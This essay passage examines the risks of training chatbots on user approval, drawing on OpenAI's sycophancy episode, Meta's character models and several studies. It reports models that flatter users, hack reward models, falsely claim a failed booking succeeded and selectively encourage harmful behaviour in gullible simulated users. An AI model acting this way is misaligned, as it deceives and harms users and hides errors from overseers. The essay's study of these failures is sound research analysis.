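OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments would have helped in April because they make testers' unease a formal consideration in the decision to release.

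OpenAI made another, less convincing promise in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But people may be satisfied with flattery for a long time. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes experiments with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise to the other person in a dispute. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again. A company that measured satisfaction by whether people came back could therefore still reward flattery.

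OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in its next main model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became less common, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If similar graders produced the training score and the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with those graders, but a fall this large is still encouraging.

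OpenAI continued to learn from users' behaviour. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which of several models should answer a question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and whether the answers were measured as correct.

### When approval rewards deception

In simulations, researchers had already produced much worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They did this over several rounds, training each new version on the ratings of the previous one.

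In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking software failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. The training had penalized the chatbot for disclosing an error, which is a particularly bad result for anyone who hopes that ratings will correct errors.

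In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions included subtle signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use these signs to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. An average rating across all users would hardly reveal such a problem, and might even improve.

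Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though the chatbot did better on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

The users in these experiments were language models that the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training on approval can teach a model, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The 2% result makes the artificial design less of a problem, because only a few real users would need to reward bad behaviour for a model to learn it.

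*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicted when users would give an answer a "love" reaction. The researchers tested three chatbots on real users: a baseline, one trained moderately to earn these reactions, and one trained aggressively. Each answered at least a million messages. The more weight the training put on love reactions, the more of them the chatbot received. But the aggressively trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, a fault that a company counting only love reactions would have missed.

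### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's experience with its AI characters helps explain why a chatbot might learn to say goodbye too soon. Nie and colleagues developed fifteen versions of the model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025. They ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the later eight, usually with a tenth of users in each group.

They measured engagement in two ways. "Breadth" is how regularly the average person uses the characters at all, and "depth" is how much people use them, counting only those who use them at least once. Seven of the eight versions improved both measures. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Depth would also rise if a new version drove away people who chatted only a little, but the rise in breadth makes that explanation less likely.

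Version 12 was the exception, as breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta had trained two reward models, one on conversations with the public and the other on conversations with internal testers and contractors. The first scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for most successful versions. The second did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit flaws in the first reward model. They now try to keep the win rate on that model below 65%, because an unusually high rate suggests that the chatbot has learned to raise its reward score without giving answers people like better.

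Trained annotators supplied the main reward by comparing pairs of answers, so these gains are not evidence that users' clicks are a good training target. The researchers did build models to predict clicks and other signals, but found four biases that made them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning:

| Bias | What users do | What the predictor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They skip the chatbot's clarifying questions and rate the final answer | To prefer long answers to useful questions |
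| Ending bias | They often click thumbs-up as a conversation ends, amid thanks and good wishes | To reward flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratings | They rate some activities, such as romantic role play, more or less favourably than others | To recognise the activity instead of judging the answer |
| Earlier mood | They show pleasure or annoyance earlier in the conversation | To score the user's mood instead of the latest answer |

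The ending bias could also explain the unnecessary goodbyes in the test of love reactions. The delayed feedback would be a serious problem for medical questions. A chatbot is right to ask for a patient's weight before suggesting a dose, but the predictor would give that question a low score.

Meta therefore uses the predictions only as additional scores when it ranks several possible answers to the same message. This should reduce the effect of the user's activity and earlier mood, because all the answers follow the same conversation. It does not remove the preference for long answers or farewells.

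Engagement is also a different goal from correcting errors. One of the signals Meta kept records a success when the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of an answer, so even a reply of "No, that's wrong" counts in the answer's favour. Meta also tried predicting thumbs-down clicks and written feedback, which would be more useful for finding mistakes, but kept only the predictors for continued conversations and thumbs-up clicks.

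Training for conversation can also make a model worse at other things. Before launch, version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. The new versions did get better at following the instructions that defined their characters, and the loss in mathematics may not matter much to people who want an entertaining character. But someone who asked a character for a medicine dose would care more about accuracy than about how long people keep chatting.

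### Can a model learn from what users write?

A written complaint contains more information than a click. If a user writes that the chatbot calculated a dose for an adult instead of a child, a model trained on that complaint can learn both that the answer was wrong and what to change. Recent studies disagree about how much this helps.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a language model search real conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, for messages in which users complained about the previous answer. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of the chatbots in the conversations, then wrote new answers, some using the complaint and others using only the original question. The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers at a time.

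The table gives their results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench's are longer and more complex. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encouraging praised answers, discouraging criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
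| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that led to complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints produced the best scores on the short questions but greatly lowered both models' scores on the long ones. The results for LMSYS were similar on the long questions and more mixed on the short ones. Most of the improvement over the original models came from copying GPT-4o-mini, which worked well even on random questions.

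Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often reveal wishes the user had not stated at first. A model trained on complaints may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but interferes with precise instructions. Mislabelled data may also have hurt the results. In a check against human-labelled conversations, about four in ten messages that the software identified as feedback were not feedback.

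Some users praised a chatbot for breaking its rules and helping with something harmful. Training on that praise would make it more likely to do so again.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest and that automated judges don't detect its usefulness. They planted four kinds of error in good answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, they changed a command to delete inactive accounts from a database so that it deleted every account. A model then tried to correct each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment.

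A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors when given a comment that explained the correction, compared with 86.3% without a comment. Such comments raised a small model's rate by more than 30 percentage points. Even a comment that only marked the answer as wrong raised the large model's rate to 89.7%. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the large model resolved 89% with the user's comment and 70% without it.

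The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, and had a strong language model compare the two revisions without seeing the comment. It chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time for the large model's answers to planted errors, and only 34% of the time for real complaints. It often preferred an answer that had better style but still contained the error.

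If that is typical, companies that use language models to grade each new version may reject some of the corrections their users asked for. It may also explain part of the earlier result, since Liu and colleagues used automated judges too. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that the poor scores on long questions were a judging error.

The figures for planted errors are also more reliable than those for real complaints. Another language model judged whether each revision had solved the problem, and it agreed well with human checkers on planted errors but only weakly on real complaints. For real complaints, "resolved" means roughly that the new answer did what the user asked. If a user wrongly insisted that a safe dose was too low, a chatbot that raised the dose would count as resolving the complaint.

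### People who cannot see the mistake

Even an accurate reading of the user's reaction will not reveal an error the user does not know about. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that learned from simulated customers for up to a year. In most experiments, a model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in an imitation online store. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes.

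When the judge had access to the true result, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. A more realistic judge relied on customers' reactions, which it sometimes misread. The model bought nothing for one customer, who wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving, and the judge gave this the highest score. Three of the five models trained with that judge fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night because they had learned to repeat their failures.

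Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five models trained with it scored 53–60 after two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though at least nine in ten of their lessons were correct. They received only about two lessons a day because few customers gave a clear verdict, but Kongsilp did not establish whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

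In the last experiment, the model worked in customer service, where customers could not see whether it had changed their booking or order. Many sincerely thanked it after it had failed. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training on the accepted attempts cut the share of test tasks completed by the larger of Kongsilp's two models from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, so the misplaced thanks cannot explain the whole decline.

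These models were very small, and in the store they mostly learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may be less fragile. But if customers do not know that a booking failed, no model can learn of the failure from their thanks. A patient who thanks a chatbot for the wrong dose does not know about the error either, nor does the borrower until she sees her credit file.

### Using feedback without rewarding approval

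A company can learn from users without training its model to please them, for example by using their conversations as tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to check the new answers for prohibited content. Flattering the user would not improve a model's results on such a test. But the test cannot show how users would have reacted to the new answers, and the software can miss errors.

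Companies can also build tests around known failures. For an update to ChatGPT in October 2025, OpenAI wrote tests for emotional reliance and mental health based on cases that its existing models handled badly. It worked on the changes with more than 170 mental health experts, who could recognise a harmful answer even when the distressed person who received it would have given it a thumbs-up. Later that month, OpenAI reported that answers falling short of its standards were 65–80% less common.

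Feedback can instead be used to decide which examples enter the training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model discard comments that reflected only one person's preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The model kept 47.9% of the comments, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample. This filtering keeps one user's taste from changing everyone's answers, but it does not test whether the remaining comments are true. Kongsilp's results also suggest that a strict filter may leave too little data to learn from.

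The safest way to use a user's reaction is as a reason for someone to investigate. Meta did this when its chatbot characters kept replying in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Staff collected failures from real conversations and found that the reward model gave higher scores to English answers to Hindi messages, so training harder on those scores could have made the problem worse. They gathered new comparisons to correct the bias and trained the chatbot on better examples. On a difficult set of test messages, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

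The same approach would work for the user who received the wrong dose. A thumbs-down would send the answer to a pharmacist, who would check it against a reliable source. If it was wrong, the company would add the question to its permanent tests and train the model on the correct answer. The pharmacist would also need to check some answers that users liked, since many people with a wrong dose would have no reason to complain. This review costs far more than counting clicks, so a company would have to reserve it for subjects such as medicine, where a popular wrong answer can injure someone.
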